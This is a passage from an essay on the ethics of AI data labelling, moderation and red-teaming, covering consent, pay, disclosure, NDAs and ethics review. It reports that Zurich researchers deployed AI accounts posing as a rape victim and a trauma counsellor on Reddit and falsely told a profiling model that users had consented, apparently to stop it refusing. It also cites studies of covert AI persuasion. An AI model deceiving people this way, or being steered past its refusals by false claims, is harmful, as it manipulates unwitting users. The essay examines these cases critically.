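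The association also wants an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In a study of data work in Asia and Africa, the German development agency GIZ (2026) says these agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm. They can also make it harder to leave. One American interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity complained of being unable to describe the work properly on a CV. If a clause that protects a client's secrets leaves a worker with fewer alternatives, the company has helped to create the weak position it benefits from.

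Asia is a campaigner, and reporters look for people with bad experiences. Accounts like these can show how someone comes to feel unable to refuse, but not how many labellers feel that way.

### What companies say about opting out

Some companies say that nobody has to do this work. Scale AI states that Outlier contributors receive advance notice of sensitive topics, and that they can drop a project at any time and still work on the platform. If Scale keeps to this, a contractor who declines a self-harm project will not lose her account. But an account doesn't guarantee tasks, so she also needs to know whether Scale will keep offering her as much ordinary work as before. *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a lawsuit over psychological harm, also concerns the company's treatment of contractors.

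Microsoft's red team gives similar advice from the employer's side. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that AI red teams have "processes that enable operators to disengage when needed", along with mental health resources, but they do not discuss pay. A salaried red-teamer can step away for an afternoon without losing income, while someone paid by the task may lose the afternoon's earnings and so be less free to disengage.

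A contractor's freedom to refuse also depends on the type of company. The Dutch research group SOMO distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Telus, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service, from platforms such as Scale AI, where a large pool of people complete individual projects or tasks. An outsourcing firm can move an employee to another queue and keep paying her. Platform workers don't have shifts, so someone who opts out of a task keeps earning only if other tasks are available.

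### Why European regulators distrust consent given to an employer

European regulators have faced a version of this problem in the monitoring of workers. The privacy group noyb, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), announced on 27 October that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb alleges that Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelance workers, tracks them invasively and makes them pass biometric identity checks before they can earn money.

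*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to noyb, trackers linked to companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook send out information about contributors while they work. Researchers reported finding as many as 19 trackers and said someone could use the records to replay a work session. noyb also says four contributors asked to see their personal data and received no answer.

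Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidentiality and ensure accurate payment. By early November no regulator had found that Scale had done anything wrong.

Even if every contributor agreed, their consent might not be valid under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, accepts consent as a reason for using someone's data only if the person gave it freely. Consent is not free if the person would suffer for refusing or withdrawing it. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that employees can seldom refuse an employer's request without fearing the consequences. Employers should therefore usually rely on another legal basis.

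The board allows for exceptions, and gives the example of a film crew coming to an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives anyone who minds an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Those who stay have consented, even though the request came from their employer, because they could have refused without any disadvantage.

Outlier's workers are officially freelance, although noyb argues that platforms often label people self-employed to get around labour law. The label shouldn't much affect whether their consent is free. Regulators distrust employees' consent because employees depend on the employer asking for it, and a freelancer who gets all her work from one platform may depend on it just as much.

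Scale does not rely on consent for one part of its monitoring. Popular AI reports that a company notice from August 2026 describes a tool that captures some contributors' screens about once a minute. The notice gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, which means the company's needs have to be weighed against the worker's rights. A contributor who refuses to share her screen cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it, but she can still work on projects without monitoring.

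That is fairly close to offering someone another desk, if there are enough unmonitored projects and they pay about as well. If there are hardly any, a contractor who refuses may keep her account but have almost no income. The GDPR covers the use of personal data and gives nobody a right to refuse work on self-harm dialogues. But the board's reasoning applies just as well to that work, because the contractor also depends on the platform that is asking her to do it.

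### No loss of other work or pay

The rule that carries over from the sterilisation cases is that nobody should lose other work or pay for refusing a task or stopping partway through. If the contractor turns down the self-harm project, her ordinary tasks should keep coming as if she had never been asked, at the same $15 an hour. If she accepts and stops after 40 minutes, the platform should pay her for that time at the higher rate, which comes to $14.67, whether or not the chatbot did anything wrong. She has no claim to the extra $7 an hour for hours she did not work, because missing out on a bonus for work she turned down is not a penalty.

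Some people would probably accept the higher rate, do very little and then stop, and a company might object to paying them. But anyone who pays by the hour has this problem, and the platform can look at what a contractor typed before she stopped. It can also end a project for everyone when the client no longer needs it, but it must not give a contractor fewer ordinary tasks because she said no.

Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who took part in the American study, suggests something similar for people already doing the work. She would limit jobs involving sensitive content to between six months and a year, then move people to other work at equivalent pay. If the new work paid less, a worker who had come to rely on the higher rate would have a reason to hide her distress.

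The platform should tell the contractor about the rule before she answers, just as Judge Gesell wanted women to hear that their benefits were safe before anyone asked for their consent. It also has to make sure what it tells her is true. She cannot check this herself, but the platform has records of who declined a project and what work it offered them afterwards. If people who refuse self-harm projects later receive fewer ordinary tasks than similar people who were never asked, the platform's promise is false, even if no manager meant to punish anyone.

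## What must people be told before they are exposed?

Even when the contractor can turn down the self-harm project without losing other work, she can't decide well if the platform describes it only as "sensitive content", which could mean swearing or beheadings. Some contractors AlgorithmWatch interviewed had to pick out "inappropriate" chatbot responses, an equally vague term that covered violent material.

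The table lists what she needs to know, with invented answers that are specific enough to help her decide.

| What she needs to know | An answer she could use |
|---|---|
| Kind of material | Text conversations about suicide and self-injury, with no images or video |
| Intensity | Some replies may describe methods in detail |
| Amount and pace | At most two hours a day, with no time limit on each conversation |
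| Viewing or creating | She writes the suicidal user's messages herself |
| Effects | Many people feel worse straight afterwards. Some people in similar jobs have become seriously ill, and nobody knows how often red-teaming does this |
| Purpose | The developer will use the conversations to train its chatbot to respond safely |
| Client | A named company or, if the name is secret, what kind of organisation it is |
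| Support | Free counselling from an outside service that tells the platform nothing about her |
| Pay if she stops | $22 an hour for the time she has worked, and her ordinary tasks continue |
| Limits on speaking | She may not publish prompts or name the client, but she may tell anyone how the work affects her |

A job description can easily understate how intense the work is. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described labellers zooming in on dead people's wounds to draw outlines around them. Someone who agrees to label photographs of crime scenes may expect only to glance at each one. Moderators in research cited by Pendse and colleagues found video much harder to watch with the sound on, so applicants should be told whether they can mute it.

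The client's name may affect whether a contractor is willing to do the work, even though it doesn't change what she sees. Scale AI's clients include the US Defense Department, and a pacifist might refuse to label even harmless pictures for it. Which information is material depends partly on the person. A contractor whose brother killed himself may need to ask questions that wouldn't occur to others, so the platform should give her someone to ask.

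### The moderators in Barcelona's glass tower

In 2018 Facebook chose the Torre Glòries, a Barcelona skyscraper, for one of its European moderation centres, run by the contractor Competence Call Center. Bay Radio's *Facebook 'fake news' office opens in Barcelona* described a centre that would fight misleading headlines. But when Worldcrunch reported from the tower, the 800 people working there were also deciding whether to delete pornography, hate content and terrorist propaganda.

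El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) reports that the moderators it covers were assured they were tracking false news, but spent years looking at the worst of social media in strict secrecy. It describes their mental health as sacrificed to train AI. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) adds that nobody told them what the work was for.

In a similar complaint, a woman who moderated TikTok videos in Barcelona alleges that her employer, the contractor Majorel, hid from recruits how extreme the work would be (Catalan News, 2025). She reviewed users' reports of "extreme violence", mostly in videos of one to four minutes.

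If these accounts are right, the moderators lacked two important facts. They would have discovered what the material was like soon after they started, though by then some may have left another job to take this one. But they could have worked for years without learning that their decisions trained AI. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) explains that when a moderator judges whether a post breaks the rules, the decision becomes an example from which a model can learn to filter posts itself.

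Facebook did not hide its interest in AI. It showed the centre to journalists in 2019, and The Drum (2019) reported on how AI might help with the work. Software was already flagging some of the posts that moderators reviewed, but a moderator could know this without knowing that her answers would train the software.

Facebook could fairly reply that a beheading video is just as horrible however the moderator's decision is used afterwards. Hiding the material is also worse than hiding that use, because it hides the risk of illness. But some people would want to know that they were training a possible replacement. RMIT expects many of the people who helped train these models to lose their jobs as AI takes over more moderation. AI may not have caused the layoffs in Barcelona. Telus, the Canadian company behind the contractor, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 because its contract with Facebook's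 owner, Meta, had ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

The press reports available in 2020 don't excuse an employer who described the job falsely. An applicant could have read them and guessed what the work involved, but applicants shouldn't have to check a job offer against news coverage.

### Kenyan workers at Sama

Similar questions had come up earlier in Nairobi, where the American company Sama provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a moderator she calls Wabe. Within a few weeks of starting, he was seeing his friends' faces in the material he moderated. Sama could not have predicted that, but any company that gives people material from their own region can warn them that they may recognise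 someone.

Sama also labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and self-harm to help OpenAI build a filter for ChatGPT. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some told Time that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. The difference matters to someone deciding whether she can cope with the work. A written daily limit, agreed at the start, would have left much less room for dispute.

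### What companies promise

OpenAI has publicly accepted that red-teamers should give informed consent. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. They call informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources "crucial".

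But they don't explain what red-teamers must know before they can consent. They give much more detail on the instructions for the work itself, which might cover the model's known abilities and safeguards, how to use the interface, which risks to look for and how to record results. A red-teamer could receive all those instructions and still not know how the work might affect her.

OpenAI answers some of the practical questions for members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts. It pays them for their time and lets them decide how much to give, and they work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The possible subjects include child safety, so someone who joined as a chemist could later be invited to a very different project. She would need a new explanation before accepting.

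Scale AI has responded to lawsuits by saying that it warns workers about sensitive content. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, who had worked through its Outlier platform, sued the company over pay and working conditions. Scale would not discuss the case, but its spokesman, Tom Channick, said its safeguards included "advanced notice of the sensitive nature of the work" and that contributors had access to health and wellness programmes (Gold, 2024, *Scale AI sued by former worker alleging unlawful business practices*). In 2025 Scale told the news agency AFP that it always warned workers in advance.

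Workers who have sued Scale say the topics they had to discuss with a chatbot included how to poison a person and how to commit suicide. Scale may well have warned them, but a worker told only that a project contains sensitive topics wouldn't know that she would have to ask for advice on poisoning.

McKinney's complaint also suggests why workers might not read a better notice. It alleges that Scale did not pay contributors for reading project guidelines or attending compulsory training. If that is true and the warning is in the guidelines, contributors have a reason to skim it, because they aren't paid for the time they spend reading.

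People should also be told how fast they will have to work. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reported that the complaint alleges workers had too little time to draft safe answers to questions about self-harm and violence. Someone might be willing to write carefully about suicide but not to do it under time pressure. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, McKinney also alleged that Scale moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale has since settled the case, and these remain allegations.

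The law firm Epstein Becker Green already advises employers to tell workers what types of data they will handle and to let them opt out of disturbing content. A company that follows this advice still has to decide how specific to be about the data.

### When nobody knows what the model will produce

Red-teamers testing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI could hardly have warned the first person to hear this, because outside testers are there partly to find problems the developer hasn't thought of. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teamers in exploratory projects often receive open-ended instructions and test the model as they choose. They may also work with an early version that has no safeguards.

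The developer can still describe the range of material testers are likely to encounter. The developer knows whether the model produces text, images or speech, whether the safeguards are switched off, and what earlier testers found. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3, an image generator, exposed gaps in its safeguards against sexually explicit pictures and images of self-harm, so anyone testing its successor should hear about both. Similarly, after one tester unexpectedly heard a model speak in her own voice, someone could have warned the next tester that this might happen.

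Because the contractor learns this gradually, her consent should come in stages. She could begin by agreeing only to a paid half-hour trial with fairly mild conversations. The next day, when she knows a little about how the work affects her, the platform could ask whether she wants to continue. It should ask again before any important change, such as a move from text to images, a new kind of abuse, longer hours or a model without safeguards. Until she agrees, she should stay on the work she has already accepted.

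Consent can already need renewing in other settings. Kim and colleagues' volunteers had to agree again on the day, and consent to federally funded sterilisation expires after 180 days.

It makes sense to ask a contractor for consent when the work changes, and perhaps once a fortnight in between. Asking before every prompt would be useless, since after the twentieth request she would click "yes" without reading it. The regular check is meant to catch changes in the contractor herself. People who work with distressing content often grow numb to it, as Pendse and colleagues point out, so she may not notice that she is getting worse.

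Pendse and colleagues borrow an exercise from journalists who handle traumatic footage. Before starting, each person writes down how stress usually shows in their behaviour, emotions, beliefs and body. The signs might include drinking more, missing deadlines, becoming tearful, feeling sick or doubting that the work has any point. The contractor could look at her own list at each check, which would be more definite than asking herself whether she feels all right. She should be able to keep the list private, because otherwise she might leave things out for fear of losing work.

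### What confidentiality agreements should allow

Developers have a good reason to keep some of this work secret. If a red-teamer publishes a new way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, others can use it before the developer fixes the fault. But an overly broad non-disclosure agreement can keep a person from learning what she is agreeing to, or from getting help afterwards.

The platform can avoid part of this problem by having the contractor sign a narrow agreement to keep the project's details private, then explaining the project, and only then asking whether she wants to do it. If she refuses, the agreement still applies. If the client insists on anonymity, the platform should tell her that it is withholding the name and describe the intended use as fully as it can. A contractor who objects to military work could then refuse any project whose use the platform won't describe.

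NDAs usually cover the vulnerabilities that red-teamers discover, but Pendse and colleagues suggest that they may not cover red-teamers' feelings about the work. They propose that people from different companies discuss these feelings together. That's a good idea, but a frightened contractor needs to know what she is allowed to say, and she doesn't want to hire a lawyer to find out whether she can tell her doctor why she isn't sleeping. The NDA should say plainly that she can describe the general nature of the material and its effects on her to a doctor, a therapist, her family or a union. For example, she can tell a therapist that she keeps picturing a hanged man without revealing the prompt involved.

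She also needs to know what happens to anything she tells a counsellor. Some moderators avoided the counsellors their companies provided because they feared their employers would hear about it. Others worried about upsetting the counsellor. A survey cited by Pendse et al. found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while using mental health services made no clear difference. Perhaps the less distressed people found it easier to talk. Still, a company would need a strong reason to stop red-teamers on the same project from discussing how the work affects them.

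Companies can explain such limits without revealing what the limits protect. OpenAI has published information about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that the company does not tolerate retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and it allows anonymous reports. The policy mentions breaches of the law or company rules, and serious health or safety risks to customers, society or OpenAI. A red-teamer worried about her own health might not realise that the policy could cover her, so the company should tell testers plainly whether it does.

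### Does a warning reduce distress?

Warning people about distressing material probably does not make it less distressing to see. In 2023 the psychologists Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies of content warnings. They found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not change how they felt about the material when they saw it. Warnings also did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and under some conditions people became more likely to look.

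These experiments mostly involved brief exposure, so they can't show what a detailed warning does for someone about to spend months red-teaming. The finding about avoidance may be especially hard to apply to a job, where people have much more at stake than when deciding whether to read one upsetting passage. But there is no good reason to think a warning protects people from harm, so an employer who gives one still has to limit hours and provide support.

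Warnings are still useful because they give people a choice. When a surgeon tells the hairdresser about nerve damage, the operation doesn't become any safer, but he can decide whether to have it. A contractor who accepts the self-harm project after a proper warning has had the chance to refuse it, though the work may upset her just as much as it upsets someone who had no warning.

A warning helps a worker only if she understands it. The sterilisation form, with its double negative about benefits, shows how easily a required notice can fail to inform anyone. A ticked box is also weak evidence that she understood. The platform could ask her to explain in her own words what she will be writing, what it might do to her and what happens to her pay if she stops. If she has misunderstood, and says for example that she will be checking a chatbot's grammar, someone needs to explain the project again.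 Her answers should never count against her, or she will try to guess what the platform wants to hear.

Talking to someone who has done the work may help more than another page of text. Pendse and colleagues describe journalists who prepare for traumatic footage by asking colleagues what it is like to watch and which parts tend to stay with people. Such a conversation may not reduce distress either, but a former red-teamer can tell the contractor things a content label would not include, such as that writing the messages upset her more than reading the replies.

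Examples would make the work clearer still, but reading them is also exposure. The platform could start with a mild sample and describe each one before she chooses whether to read it. It should pay her for the time this takes, even if she turns the project down.

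## Do research-ethics rules cover this work?

A company can usually run the self-harm project to improve a chatbot without any outside review. If a university ran the same project to study how such work affects people, a committee would first have to review the warning given to the contractor, her pay and her right to stop.

### Nuremberg, Tuskegee and Belmont

Before the 1940s, researchers often ran dangerous experiments on people who had not agreed to them, and the public rarely heard about it. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) mentions researchers who infected intellectually disabled orphans with gonorrhoea. Attitudes began to change after the Second World War, when the world learned what doctors had done in Nazi concentration camps. The Nuremberg Code followed in 1947, and it begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent.

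American universities formalised their own rules after the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, researchers followed 399 poor Black men with latent syphilis. They recruited the men with a false promise of free health care, then left them untreated to see how the disease developed, even after an effective treatment became available.

In its 1978 Belmont Report, a national commission set out three principles for research. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means weighing a study's benefits against its risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which the Tuskegee study did not do. These principles became the foundation of the Common Rule, the 1991 federal policy on research with human subjects, which federal departments substantially revised in 2017.

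HEW issued its strict sterilisation rules in the same year as the Belmont Report, but those rules came out of the Relf lawsuit and concerned treatment. A surgeon who tied a woman's tubes was not doing research, so a research code would not have protected the patient. The 30-day wait in the sterilisation rules would not have helped the men in Tuskegee either. The sterilisation rules specify what a clinic must do, down to the notice at the top of the form, while the Common Rule leaves much more to the judgement of an IRB. A great deal therefore depends on whether a study needs IRB review.

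### Who counts as a human subject?

*Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services, sets out the test. First, the work has to be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can qualify. A company that tests a chatbot only to fix that chatbot is probably not doing research in this sense. If it sets out to learn how people in general respond to chatbots, it probably is, even if it never publishes the results.

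The researcher must also obtain information about a living person. The researcher can communicate or otherwise interact with the person, or intervene, for example by changing the person's surroundings for the study, and must then use, study or analyse the resulting information. Alternatively, the researcher can handle private information that identifies the person, such as a medical record, without meeting them.

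This second route covers more people than researchers may expect. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, gives each worker a permanent 14-character ID. Shmueli and colleagues point out that the ID also identified the worker's Amazon account, so a web search could turn up her product reviews and sometimes her name. In their view, a researcher who stores these IDs holds identifiable private information.

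Even if she is a human subject, the Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money for research or have agreed to follow it. Nearly all American universities apply it to all their research on people, whoever funds it.

Finally, many low-risk studies are exempt from most of the requirements. A study can qualify if, for instance, adults agree in advance to a harmless task and nobody can trace their answers back to them. But researchers cannot declare their own study exempt, so they still have to send it to the IRB.

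Whether someone counts as a human subject does not depend on how unpleasant the task is. Risk matters only after she counts as one, when the IRB considers, among other things, whether the study involves more than "minimal risk", meaning more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

### Data from a labeller, or about her?

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that most data labellers are like a nurse who records a patient's blood pressure for a study. The nurse provides the reading, but it is about the patient. Similarly, when a labeller marks a message as abusive, the researchers want to know about the message.

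They support this with an argument from symmetry. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. A crowdworker who does the same job should therefore count as an extra member of the research team. Otherwise every laboratory assistant who passes on a measurement would be a human subject, which is absurd.

This is a good argument about how to classify the task, but it does little to show who needs protection. A crowdworker may label five thousand abusive messages because she needs the money, whereas a professor who labels fifty has chosen the project and can take a break. Kaushik and colleagues accept that such crowdworkers can be at risk, and want employment law to address that risk.

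Shmueli and colleagues doubt that the line between "from" and "about" is so clear. Deciding whether a post is hateful may reveal a labeller's politics, and writing a story may reveal her mood. Researchers on Mechanical Turk can also see how long she took over each task. IRBs disagree too. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things or policies, such as questions about cafeteria menus, may not count as research on human subjects. Loyola University's guidance counts almost any published study that interacts with people, so the same labeller could be a human subject at Loyola and a member of staff at Whittier.

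*Beyond Fair Pay*, by Shmueli's team, calls it a grey area whether crowdworkers are human subjects, and warns that a blanket rule could have a "chilling effect" on university research. Kaushik and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe the team as wanting to treat all crowdworkers as human subjects. The main complaint in *Beyond Fair Pay* is that researchers seldom seem to ask the question. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading conferences on language technology between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it, but probably not most.

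Researchers can also avoid review by splitting a study in two. For example, one laboratory might pay people to provoke a chatbot into racism and publish the conversations with a number in place of each worker's name. A second laboratory might then download them and study which workers were best at it. Neither may need IRB review, because the first never analysed the workers, and the second never dealt with them and doesn't know who they are. A single team that did both would need review, even though the workers' experience would be the same.

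Something close to this has already happened. Kaushik and colleagues cite a 2019 study that trained a model on published, anonymised datasets to guess which worker had written a given text. They also describe a project in which crowdworkers tried to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot. The researchers sorted the offensive language into types, so someone could later work out which workers were good at which type.

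They propose adding "releases" to the federal definition, so that it covers a researcher who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" information. The first laboratory would then need approval before publishing a dataset that others could use to study its workers. The change would not apply to a team that files two separate plans and keeps the data to itself, so they also want IRBs to consider connected studies together.

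Removing names may not protect workers for much longer either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports concern that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

### Three people and the same test

Suppose a contractor spends a month sorting descriptions of child abuse for a university team that is building a filter. The team is doing research and interacts with her, but her labels are about the descriptions, so on a strict reading she is not a human subject. If the team also compares parents' labels with those of people without children, she becomes a human subject, even though she reads the same descriptions.

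The case is much clearer when researchers measure a red-teamer's distress. If a university has her rate her mood before and after each session to learn what red-teaming does to people, the ratings are about her and she is a human subject. Kim and colleagues had approval for a study of this kind. But if her employer collects the same ratings only to decide who needs a break, it isn't seeking general knowledge and the Common Rule does not apply. Anthropic's mood surveys are harder to classify. The company published the results, which makes the crowdworkers look like human subjects, but the Common Rule doesn't require a private company spending its own money to send such a survey to an IRB.

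The last case is a volunteer in a persuasion study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of it. The researchers changed what these people read and then analysed their opinions, so they were plainly human subjects. IRBs at Yale and Columbia reviewed the study and found it exempt.

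Under this test, a month of reading about child abuse may get no ethics review, even though hearing a few arguments about welfare policy gets two. Eight weeks of that persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

A company that ran all three projects with its own money would usually not need IRB review for any of them. Some companies have their own review committees, but the companies decide what those committees review. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of scholars, says companies are probably running many more unethical experiments than universities are. The paper gives no figures, which would be hard to find given the nature of the complaint.

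### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Some people take part in evaluations without knowing it. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose argument changes the poster's mind earns a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling the posters or the volunteer moderators.

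According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account that looked human posted the winning reply after a short delay. For about a third of the posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. These personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary users' comments.

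A researcher checked every AI-generated reply for harmful content before it was posted on Reddit. Even so, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent", according to instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was false, and was presumably meant to stop the model from refusing.

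According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university said the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They had also changed the plan. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* says the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and nobody consulted it again about personalising them.

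The committee could not have stopped them anyway, because its opinions are not legally binding. Switzerland's law on human research covers studies of disease and how the body works. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside that law, according to the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty's guide for applicants.

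### Could the researchers have done without consent?

An ethics committee can sometimes let researchers go ahead without consent. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can grant this waiver only if it finds that the risk is minimal, that the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and that the research isn't practicable without it. The rule did not apply in Zurich, but Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, lists similar conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She adds that the knowledge must be worth it, and that researchers must tell people as soon as possible afterwards.

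The university maintained that the risks were minimal. This has some merit, since people who argue with strangers on Reddit meet liars every day. Hurst replies that people do not share traumatic events in everyday life, so an AI that poses as a trauma therapist probably takes the study out of the low-risk category. For example, a woman who had been raped might describe it to someone she took for a fellow survivor, and later learn that she had been writing to a program.

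The researchers' best argument was that the study would have been impossible if people had known about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did find that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to. But Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion on people who had agreed to be in a study and knew they might see persuasive material. They concede that this knowledge may have weakened the effect. Consent therefore makes a study somewhat less realistic, but that is a much smaller loss than giving up the research.

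None of this explains why the researchers did not ask the moderators. Hurst compares a forum to a school, where a researcher would speak to the head before approaching the pupils. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who got in touch first, but would not accept researchers manipulating the forum's members. The researchers had a reason to ask because the moderators might well have said no.

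The researchers planned to debrief the forum afterwards, which means telling people what the study was really about and why this was hidden from them. According to Hurst, debriefing must include a chance to withdraw one's data. The moderators told the forum instead, on 26 April 2025. By then many of the people involved would have been hard to reach. The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts but dropped 583 of them from the analysis because those posts had since disappeared from the forum. The people who wrote them may also have read the replies.

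The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments. The faculty's guide now requires researchers who have deceived people to explain the deception as soon as they finish collecting data. If they recorded people secretly, they also need written consent before using the recordings. But the person in charge of a study still decides whether to apply for review, according to the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026).

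### How to deceive people who have agreed to it

In several studies from 2026, participants agreed to some deception without knowing what form it would take. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked to an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive. On the consent form, the researchers warned them of "mild persuasive language", told them they could stop at any time, and said that some details were being withheld to keep the results valid. Afterwards the researchers revealed the incentive, asked participants to rate how wrong it was, and explained the whole study.

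In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew they would be talking to an AI that imitated a person, but not that it would change its conversational strategy. Interviewers revealed this in stages so that they could first hear what participants thought of the chatbot. Participants could then withdraw their data. When a chatbot behaves like a friend, the debriefing may itself be upsetting, because participants learn that some of the warmth was designed.

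Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) consented to the experiment but did not learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers did not ask them to guess, because the question might have affected their later conversations. A university ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved this.

Deception can also turn an ordinary labelling task into research on the labeller. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of written responses, chose the one they preferred and explained why. On some trials, the researchers showed them the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it. The participants had consented through the recruitment platform's standard procedure and received a written explanation at the end. A company that used the same deception on its own labellers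 as a quality check might never tell them.

A study can leave people with false beliefs even if it hides nothing about its method. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The consent form said that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone who had heard the false arguments had to complete a correction before leaving.

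Researchers can keep their hypothesis secret, because a debriefing can correct a false belief afterwards. But if they plan to show people beheadings, they have to say so beforehand, because a debriefing can't undo what someone has seen. An employer has even less excuse for secrecy, because it has no experiment that the truth would spoil. This applies to the employer of the moderators in Barcelona if they were told that they would be checking false news.

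### Should ethics committees review more of this work?

The case for extending review is that a labeller's risk depends on what she reads, not on whether the researchers are studying her or the text. Shmueli and colleagues think that repeated exposure to violent or hateful material may exceed minimal risk. They mention people who labelled broadcast news around 2000 and had nightmares about the task. A committee can also raise problems before anyone is hurt, and has less reason than the researchers to overlook them. The Zurich committee gave the researchers good advice, which was to tell participants more and obey the forum's rules. Had they followed it, they could not have run the experiment as they did.

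Review takes time, however. Zurich's committee meets about every two months and wants applications two weeks beforehand, so a team that misses the deadline by a day waits about ten weeks for the next meeting it can apply to. That delay would be very difficult for a developer who needs to test a model before release. But the committee also approves groups of studies for up to four years, and researchers need to reapply only if a change raises a new concern on the checklist. A red team could get this approval for text, for example, and apply again before moving to video.

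Lack of expertise is harder to fix. Hurst admits that if she had been on the committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A board that mostly reads applications for surveys may not know what a model produces without its safeguards. It would need a member who has done red-teaming, preferably one who found it unpleasant.

Requiring review could also push the work to places that have none. If universities had to send every labelling project to an IRB while companies sent none, universities would do less labelling, and labellers would not necessarily see less abusive content.

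Kaushik and colleagues would rather rely on employment law and workplace-safety rules to protect most labellers, since those apply even when no one is doing research. They are probably right about ordinary labelling. An IRB approves a study and then mostly leaves the researchers to run it, while a labeller may need someone to check her hours and workload every week. But an independent contractor who labels abuse for a private company in the United States can fall outside the research rules because nobody is studying her, and outside much of employment law because she is not an employee.

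Adding "releases" to the federal definition would still be worthwhile, because it would cover workers whose words other people use in their research. It would not help that contractor if the company doesn't release her labels.

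## What redress is there after harm?

Redress is the treatment, compensation, acknowledgement and change that a wrongdoer owes the injured person. The American women who went to court over sterilisation in the 1970s mostly got change, and almost no money. The Relf case led to federal consent rules, and the women in Los Angeles helped push California to tighten its own.

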